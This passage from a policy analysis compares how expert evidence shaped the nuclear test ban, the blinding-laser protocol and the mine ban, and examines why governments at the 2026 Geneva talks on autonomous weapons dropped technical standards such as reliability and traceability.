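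Ringdal wrote that deciding whether the network was good enough was "clearly not a seismological problem". Some people wanted a 90% chance of detecting a one-kiloton test, while others thought 30% would be enough to deter a cheat. Which figure is adequate depends partly on how many tests a cheat needs. If each test has an independent 30% chance of being detected, the chance that every test escapes detection is 70% for one test, 17% for five (0.7⁵) and about 3% for ten. A network with a 30% detection rate could therefore be adequate against a long weapons programme but poor against a single test. This calculation overstates the chance of catching a cheat who has found an underground cavity that muffles every explosion, because the tests are then not independent.

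Delegates discussing autonomous weapons have a similar problem with the word "adequately", because experiments can't determine how much risk they should accept. But the test-ban negotiators at least knew which quantity they were arguing about and roughly what the network could achieve.

### Why the treaty came in 1996

The political talks moved independently of the science. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1977 and agreed on several verification measures, including on-site inspections, but suspended the talks in 1980. In 1984, the year of the first trial, the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on a mandate to consider a ban, according to *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984; some progress on chemical weapons*. A 1986 progress report to the conference recorded a dispute among the delegations to the experts' group. Some saw the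 group's work as inseparable from progress towards a treaty, while others thought such matters lay outside its technical responsibilities.

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a paper by the British treaty verification organisation VERTIC, argues that the Group of Scientific Experts kept the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one, and credits the separation of research from negotiation. The paper goes too far in calling the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, because the conference it belonged to was also discussing a chemical weapons treaty in 1984. But the separation did let Soviet and American scientists work together while their governments disagreed about whether to have a test ban treaty.

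Negotiations finally opened in January 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and the nuclear powers had carried out some 2,000 tests between them, so they had less to lose from a ban than in the 1950s. Technology alone probably does not explain the delay. Computers and data links in the late 1970s were too slow for much of the group's plan, but the three powers broke off their talks after they had agreed on much of the verification, and the conference began negotiating a year before the third trial tested a complete system.

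The experts' work made the treaty easier to finish. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reproduces a negotiating mandate under which delegates had to take the group's work into account. The group planned its third trial partly to give negotiators technical information, according to NORSAR's *Norway's NDC* (1996). By January 1996, most of the primary seismic stations proposed for the treaty were taking part in that trial. The treaty's monitoring system has the same two tiers, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and its networks for detecting sound waves and radioactive material follow the seismic model. Console adds that the treaty's data centre in Vienna took over the trial's software, and that many of the group's members later worked for the treaty organisation or represented their countries there.

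India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. One is the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999 after opponents again questioned whether anyone could verify compliance. The seismologists therefore had a large influence on how the ban would work but much less on whether or when governments would accept it.

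### Lasers that blind

Governments negotiated the ban on blinding laser weapons within the CCW, under the same consensus rule that now governs the talks on autonomous weapons. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 with eye specialists, laser scientists, psychologists, military officers and lawyers.

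The medical evidence on blinding laser weapons was strong even though hardly anyone had used them. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light, so a beam that enters a pupil 7 millimetres wide can shrink to a spot about 0.02 millimetres across on the retina, making the light roughly 120,000 times more intense. Animal experiments and laser accidents had shown how such light damages the retina. A soldier could be blinded instantly by a beam they never saw, and surgeons could not repair the damage. Goggles protect only against the wavelengths they are designed to block.

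Rival states did not produce this evidence together, but they had little reason to dispute it because soldiers' eyes work the same way in every country. The drafters could also turn it into a measurable standard. The protocol of October 1995 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that leaves a person with less than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees at 200 feet.

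The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone. The United States was developing laser weapons that could blind, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, but neither country depended on them. Armed forces also had reason to fear a cheap weapon that could blind their own pilots.

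These interests probably explain the timing better than the medical evidence does. The ICRC finished its expert meetings in 1991, but the US defence department did not renounce lasers designed to blind until September 1995, weeks before states adopted the protocol and after Human Rights Watch had publicised the American programmes. The evidence gave governments a clear reason for a ban, and they acted on it once a ban required them to give up little.

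### Mines that injure long after a war

The evidence on mines came from injuries that had already happened. In 1991 the Red Cross surgeons Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver published a study of 757 mine casualties in the *British Medical Journal*, describing the patterns of injury, the demands on surgeons and the lasting disabilities. Four years later, in the same journal, Neil Andersson and colleagues published a survey of about 33,000 households in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. About 6% of the households had a mine victim. A third of the victims had died in the explosion, and one in ten was a child. The researchers had chosen communities affected by mines, so the 6% figure does not represent whole countries, but the survey included victims who never got to a hospital.

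Some officers said that mines saved their own soldiers' lives, a claim that casualty figures alone could not refute. In 1996 the ICRC therefore published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of 26 conflicts since 1940 by Patrick Blagden, a retired British army engineer. Blagden found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome of a war. Armies had seldom managed to lay, mark and watch their minefields as their own rules required, and the mines often injured the side that had laid them. Serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed the conclusions.

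*Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 ICRC study, usefully examined the military value of mines, which governments feared losing. It was weaker evidence than the casualty data, because the ICRC was already calling for a ban and nobody can know how many more soldiers would have died without mines. A weapon can also be useful without deciding a war. The United States argued that it still needed mines to defend South Korea, and a study of other conflicts could not prove it wrong.

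In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten their existing restrictions on mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and in Oslo in September 1997 they negotiated under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. More than 120 states signed the resulting mine ban treaty that December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland later joined but have recently left, citing the threat from Russia. They changed their minds because they saw differently what they might lose in a war, not because of new casualty data.

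### Did experts persuade governments?

The political scientist Peter Haas offered an influential account of how specialists affect international agreements in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He described an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, ways of testing claims and a policy goal. Governments that are unsure about a technical problem turn to these experts, who may then shape what the governments think their interests are. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments are more likely to reach compatible conclusions.

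The test-ban seismologists fit much of this description. They could settle many disagreements by comparing recordings, and some later helped run the system they had designed. But they did not necessarily have the same policy goal, since they represented governments that disagreed about the ban. Their shared methods seem to have been enough for the technical work.

Critics think Haas gives experts too much credit. In the same issue, James Sebenius treated experts as one participant in a bargain, whose influence depends on whether they can build a winning coalition. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that facts rarely persuade by themselves, because people select and frame them to suit their interests. The Atomic Energy Commission's figure of 400 kilometres is a good example. The 16 years between the seismologists' design and the start of negotiations also support the critics,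 though the way the treaty adopted that design supports Haas. The mine ban fits Haas's account least well, because surgeons supplied the facts but campaigners and a few governments built the coalition.

### What outsiders can measure

| Subject | Who produced the evidence | Did rivals work together on it? | What they could measure | What states stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Government seismologists | Yes, for 20 years | Size, place and often type of an event | New weapon designs, after some 2,000 tests |
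| Blinding lasers | Specialists whom the ICRC invited | No | Damage to the eye | A weapon that few armies had |
| Anti-personnel mines | Surgeons, survey teams, the ICRC | No | Deaths, injuries and lost farmland | A common weapon, though states that relied on it could stay out |
| Human control | Universities, armed forces and companies, mostly separately | Rarely | Errors in experiments and trials | Weapons that armies already use or want |

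VERTIC lists the GGE on autonomous weapons as the same kind of expert body as the seismologists' group. The two are similar mainly in name, since the GGE, unlike the seismologists' group, has never run a trial.

A group of engineers and psychologists could run joint trials, but they would find it harder to share data. An enemy can learn almost nothing about how to defeat a bomb from earthquake recordings, but could use the error rates of targeting software, broken down by weather and type of vehicle, to work out when to move and how to disguise a tank.

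The larger difference is that violations of the earlier treaties leave physical evidence that removing human approval would not. An underground nuclear explosion registers on seismometers in other countries, so seismologists in Norway recorded a Soviet test in Kazakhstan without Soviet cooperation. Surgeons can count mine victims, and doctors could examine a blinded soldier's injuries. If an army stops asking a soldier to approve each strike, the munition flies the same way and leaves the same wreckage. Sealed records could partly replace this missing evidence, but only if the state that used the weapon cooperated.

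## Why negotiating positions lag the evidence

By September 2026, delegates in Geneva could have known that a larger search area multiplies the chance of a wrong strike, that human supervisors miss many of a machine's mistakes, and that engineers can often trace an error if someone has kept the data. Yet the text governments agreed on sets no maximum area, provides no way to check supervision and apparently doesn't require logs. There are at least six explanations for this gap. All could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about who objects, to what and when.

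| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Any one state can veto | Most governments accept technical wording, and a few remove it |
| Fast autonomous systems promise a military advantage | The governments that invest most in them resist most |
| Armies keep test data secret | Delegates clash over requests for data |
| Technical words lack an agreed legal meaning | Objections fade once someone supplies definitions |
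| Lawyers outnumber engineers, and small delegations cannot keep up | Technical wording disappears late, fast and without much notice |
| A technical standard may become a legal duty | Governments accept the same words at home and in voluntary texts |

### The veto and the majority

On the first morning of the group's last session, Brazil spoke for 39 parties to the convention, including France, Germany, Norway and Pakistan. They considered the chair's June text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria said the same for the African parties. According to the United Nations transcript, Nigeria, an observer that supported both statements, listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the text's essential provisions. By the end of the week, the text no longer contained any of those four terms. These governments' positions therefore did not lag far behind the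 evidence, and the consensus rule explains much of the gap between those positions and the outcome.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the same rule worked at the November review conference. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed wording. On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both had been removed. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, no finding about weapons could have changed the result that night, because the head of delegation had no authority to act on it.

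But the majority had a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, 65 of the 128 parties could have called a conference to negotiate a protocol, and 70 were ready to negotiate. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. Other governments were wary of going ahead without the military powers. South Korea stressed the importance of "bringing all major states into the process", and South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks to another forum. These governments seem to accept the veto because they think rules without the United States, Russia and China would achieve little.

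The veto also does not explain why nobody proposed numerical limits. The June text set no minimum reliability and no maximum search area, although 39 parties were willing to negotiate on it. Majority voting has not produced such limits either. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, but it only arranged consultations.

### Haste and the shortage of engineers

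The chair circulated his revised draft on the morning of 3 September, asked for first reactions at 12:30 and planned to go through it paragraph by paragraph that afternoon. IANS reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. A delegation of two or three people could hardly check each change with its capital, let alone with an engineer.

Most of the delegations that spoke about the technical terms wanted to keep them, so governments did not lose the terms through inattention. Time pressure probably mattered more, because by Friday night a government that insisted on the word "reliable" risked ending three years of work without a report.

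The dominance of lawyers did affect what delegates discussed. On the first morning, the United States raised several points about the description of an autonomous weapon. One was that the text should say "human beings", because "human" is generally an adjective. Another, closer to engineering, was that the group should not confuse a target's characteristics with the criteria that software applies when deciding whether to engage it. A turret is a characteristic of a tank, while a minimum match score of 90 is a criterion that somebody sets. In the invented case of the tractor, investigators needed that distinction to find the captain's part in the mistake. Lawyers can evidently draft with technical precision when their government wants them to, so a shortage of engineers explains at most part of the lag.

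The obvious remedy is to hold more technical meetings, which would suit a government that can send ten lawyers but add to the burden on one that sends a single diplomat. When governments prepared for the review conference, the United States proposed more sessions each year and subgroups for specific legal or technical issues. Panama wanted at most five days of meetings if the new mandate resembled the old one, because the disarmament calendar was already crowded.

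### Undefined words and secret data

The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations thought the technical terms were not agreed concepts of humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. If this had been the main obstacle, definitions should have helped. The University of Nottingham offered some that afternoon, but the terms were still dropped the next night. This is only weak evidence that the main obstacle lay elsewhere, because an observer's proposal carries little weight and the delegates had only a day to consider it.

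The description of an autonomous weapon is a better test. Governments had argued about it for a decade, and the United States told the preparatory meeting that agreement on it "has long eluded us", according to the United Nations transcript. Governments settled the description in the same week that they gave up on reliability. Delegates can apparently agree on difficult wording when enough of them want the provision that contains it.

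"Predictable" may have been a special case. In an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, Liivoja describes how the Geneva group turned the word from a descriptive engineering term into a possible standard of governance. He finds that national policies on military AI largely avoid it, so few governments could have drawn on a definition of their own. The United States did not have this difficulty with "reliable" and "traceable", which its defence department has used since 2020.

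Secrecy contributes less directly to the lag. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* names the problem in its title, and armies have good reason to hide the conditions in which their software fails. But hardly anyone requested such data in September, so delegates did not clash over it. Even the proposal on operational logs would have left the logs with the state.

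Secrecy does more damage before the talks begin. Armed forces keep their crews' results to themselves, which is partly why researchers publish results on cadets, students and volunteers. Diplomats who disagree about whether an army can meet a reliability standard therefore have few published figures to check. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would help only a little, because it concerns how states carry out their legal obligations and does not mention failure rates.

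### The value of speed

On 30 September, less than four weeks after the group finished its report, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that requires the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation needed. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

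The department is also buying AI for its planners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on its classified networks. A chatbot helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half, according to a Washington Post report that IANS summarises. A military that gets used to that pace will not readily accept rules that slow it down.

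The United States, Russia and Israel all invest heavily in autonomy and, consistent with this explanation, were among the firmest opponents of the technical terms. Ukraine is an exception, since it relies on drones but supported strict testing and the reliability requirement. It also reminded the group that an instrument would depend on "the readiness of states to accept it".

The Ukrainian position makes sense because a duty to use reliable weapons does not slow a drone in flight, although the testing it requires can delay the drone's delivery to the front. A duty to review significant modifications could cause more delay for an army that updates its software every few weeks. The wish for speed therefore explains the American refusal to accept reviews of modified weapons better than it explains the objection to a reliability requirement, since commanders presumably want reliable weapons.

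### Washington's own rules

In February 2020, the US defence department adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department wrote them into the 2023 version of its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Department officials presented that version as proof that the United States was "a transparent global leader" in responsible military AI. The table compares the directive's text with what American diplomats did in Geneva.

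| Subject | US directive of 2023 | US position in Geneva in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Rejected "human control" in March, then accepted "control and human judgement" |
| Reliability | AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them throughout its life | Preferred to delete the requirement |
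| Traceability | Staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation | Preferred to delete the requirement |
| Changes to a weapon | Testers check it again after changes | Could not accept a duty to review significant modifications |
| Area and time | The weapon keeps to the area and period its users intended, or stops or asks for further input | Joined consensus on a report that apparently kept such limits |

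The United States requires reliability and traceability in its own weapons programmes, so its officials are unlikely to think either is technically impossible. The department may fall short of its own rules, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior-level review of a new weapon when the military need is urgent. But the directive shows that two American administrations considered these qualities sensible goals that engineers could be told to work towards. Disbelief in feasibility is therefore a poor explanation for what the United States did in September. The evidence for its position includes the American delegate's request for the deletion in an open session, as well as the anonymous sources behind the Washington Post's report.

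A better defence of the American position is that the terms mean different things in the two texts. The directive makes officials responsible for how the department develops and tests its systems. The UN draft applied the terms to a weapon's operation, and no weapon is reliable in all circumstances. A lawyer could reasonably argue that humanitarian law requires judging each attack in its circumstances, and that it is therefore wrong to regulate a fixed property of the machine.

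This was close to the official American argument. At the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". It wanted the next mandate to continue "clarifying how IHL rules apply" and to identify measures that help states comply. The United States has long treated control only as a means of obeying the law. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported that American officials considered a treaty premature and too narrow, and preferred voluntary best practices for every military use of AI.

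The argument justifies amending the requirement more than deleting it. The department's principle of reliability ties testing to "explicit, well-defined uses", so American diplomats already had established wording that would have met their objection. Instead, their delegate preferred deletion and offered to work on the concepts if the group had more time. Reluctance to accept an outside standard is therefore the more likely reason for the US position. A defence secretary can revise a directive, waive part of it or decide privately that a weapon meets it. Once the same words are in an international text, other governments can ask for an explanation.

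### The missing revision

A change in American policy is another possible reason. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence department to update the directive within 90 days. The memorandum also ordered annual reviews and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim, which was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 90 days ended on 3 September, the day the American delegate in Geneva asked the group to drop the reliability requirement. American diplomats may have been reluctant to endorse wording that their own defence department was about to abandon.

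No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so nobody outside the government can say what it changes. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democrat, had written to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops, allies and partners if a revision compressed testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, took a milder view, arguing that the directive's definitions should be updated because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

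Other signs suggest that the department wants fewer restrictions. In January, Hegseth ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate panel, however, has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

Once published, the new directive will help show which of the two explanations is right. If it still requires reliability, traceability and testing after changes, American officials were mainly unwilling to give other governments a say. If it drops those requirements, the United States was removing the same safeguards at home and abroad.

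### How a voluntary text can become a duty

Governments fought over "must" and "should" in the group's report even though it binds nobody. On the first morning, Türkiye said it did not think most of the duties in the draft had become customary law, and it feared that mandatory wording would suggest they had. Customary law binds even states that have signed no treaty, and a rule becomes custom when states consistently follow it because they believe the law requires them to. Türkiye asked for a clause saying that the text neither created nor expanded any obligation.

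The chair answered that "we are not making a legally binding instrument", and the report's recommendations include two qualifications that Türkiye considered essential. If states had worried only about legal effect, these assurances should have made the technical terms acceptable. They partly reassured Türkiye, which wanted to soften the terms with "adequately" and joined the consensus, but they did not satisfy the United States or Israel.

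A voluntary text can limit what governments can refuse later. India told the preparatory meeting that the elements agreed in 2026 "build upon and concretize" the eleven guiding principles of 2019, which were not binding either. Several treaty supporters have called the 2026 elements a starting point. A government that opposes a treaty therefore has a reason to keep measurable standards out of a voluntary report, even if it already meets them.

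### What Russia and China want

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but it told the preparatory meeting that the "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". It also expects autonomous weapons to have big advantages that could reduce harm in war.

Technical evidence has little influence in Geneva under Russia's argument that each state should choose its own form of control. A study can show that a particular form works badly, but without a common standard it cannot show that the state has broken one. Better experiments are unlikely to change Russia's position, because it is about who chooses the form of control. Russia can be more flexible on narrower points, as its proposal for realistic simulations showed.

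In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It defined unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expected of them. Very few weapons would meet this whole description. A loitering munition that a soldier can recall would not meet it, even if it chose wrong targets on one mission in five. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up much, and measurements of how well people supervise loitering munitions hardly affect its proposal.

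In September 2026 China welcomed the group's report and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention. It did not join the Americans and Russians in the public arguments over reliability, and no account of the last night blames it for the deletions. China may agree with the two countries, or it may have had no need to object because others already were.

### Softer promises

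If governments mainly fear legal duties, they should accept the same wording more easily in non-binding documents. The United States did so for several years. The political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023 contains a version of the traceability principle, under which defence staff can audit an AI system's methods, data sources and documentation. Its other provisions include testing throughout a system's life and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

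The REAIM summits on military AI followed a similar course at first:

| Summit | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries endorsed a call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action" | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles | Did not | Did not |

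The Seoul blueprint called for measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Eighteen months after endorsing it, the United States rejected the term "human control" in Geneva. It also stayed away from a UN exchange on military AI in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). That meeting could not have created legal obligations for any state. Fear of a legal duty explains American conduct up to 2024 fairly well, but by 2026 the government had become reluctant to make even voluntary commitments with a large group of states, although the evidence on human control had not weakened.

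The American government was still willing to discuss the subject with China alone. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. By contrast, the American government did put in writing the understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

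Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, "involved" sets a low standard. It covers an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds and a Patriot battery operator who has only the computer's classification to rely on. The understanding matters as a political signal between the two largest military powers, but there is no text that anyone could use to check their behaviour. Governments seem to agree more easily about human control when the wording includes little that can be measured.

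### Perhaps positions do not lag

A sceptic could answer that there is little lag to explain, because governments can read the same studies correctly and still reach different positions. Trials and demonstrations have shown that engineers can build displays, geofences and recorders to support human control, and experiments have shown that people often use such support badly. One government could conclude that a person should approve every strike, because the tools exist. Another could conclude that approval by a tired officer adds little, and prefer a small search area with no supervisor. A third could decide that a weapon which needs close supervision to be safe should not be used at all.

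The evidence largely leaves open the questions that divide the camps. No experiment has established how reliable a munition must be or how many seconds a supervisor needs, and the experts in UNIDIR's exercises split almost equally over low-risk strikes. Diplomats can therefore decline to write a number into a treaty without ignoring the science.

Some positions also do not depend on measurements. The Holy See asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", an objection that a lower error rate would not address. Treaty supporters also sometimes go beyond the evidence by treating a human decision as a dependable safeguard. The experiments give reasons to want better supervision, but they also show that a hurried approval may be a weak safeguard.

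The sceptic's case is weaker on a few practical points, where the group's text did fall behind what was known. On these points, the evidence supports the same conclusion whichever rule a government prefers. Old test results may not hold for new software or new conditions, and nobody can investigate a strike properly if the data are gone. A government can accept all this and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did when it required further testing and auditable documentation from its defence department.

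France and the United States both told the preparatory meeting that reviews of modified weapons need more discussion, and France said the same of testing methods and accountability in practice. The group may have run out of time, since it had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The new mandate makes it possible to check whether time was the obstacle. If it was, governments should be able to agree on reviewing modified weapons fairly early in the next two years, because doing so requires no concession on a ban. If the same few governments still refuse after technical experts have worked through the details, lack of time will no longer be a believable explanation.
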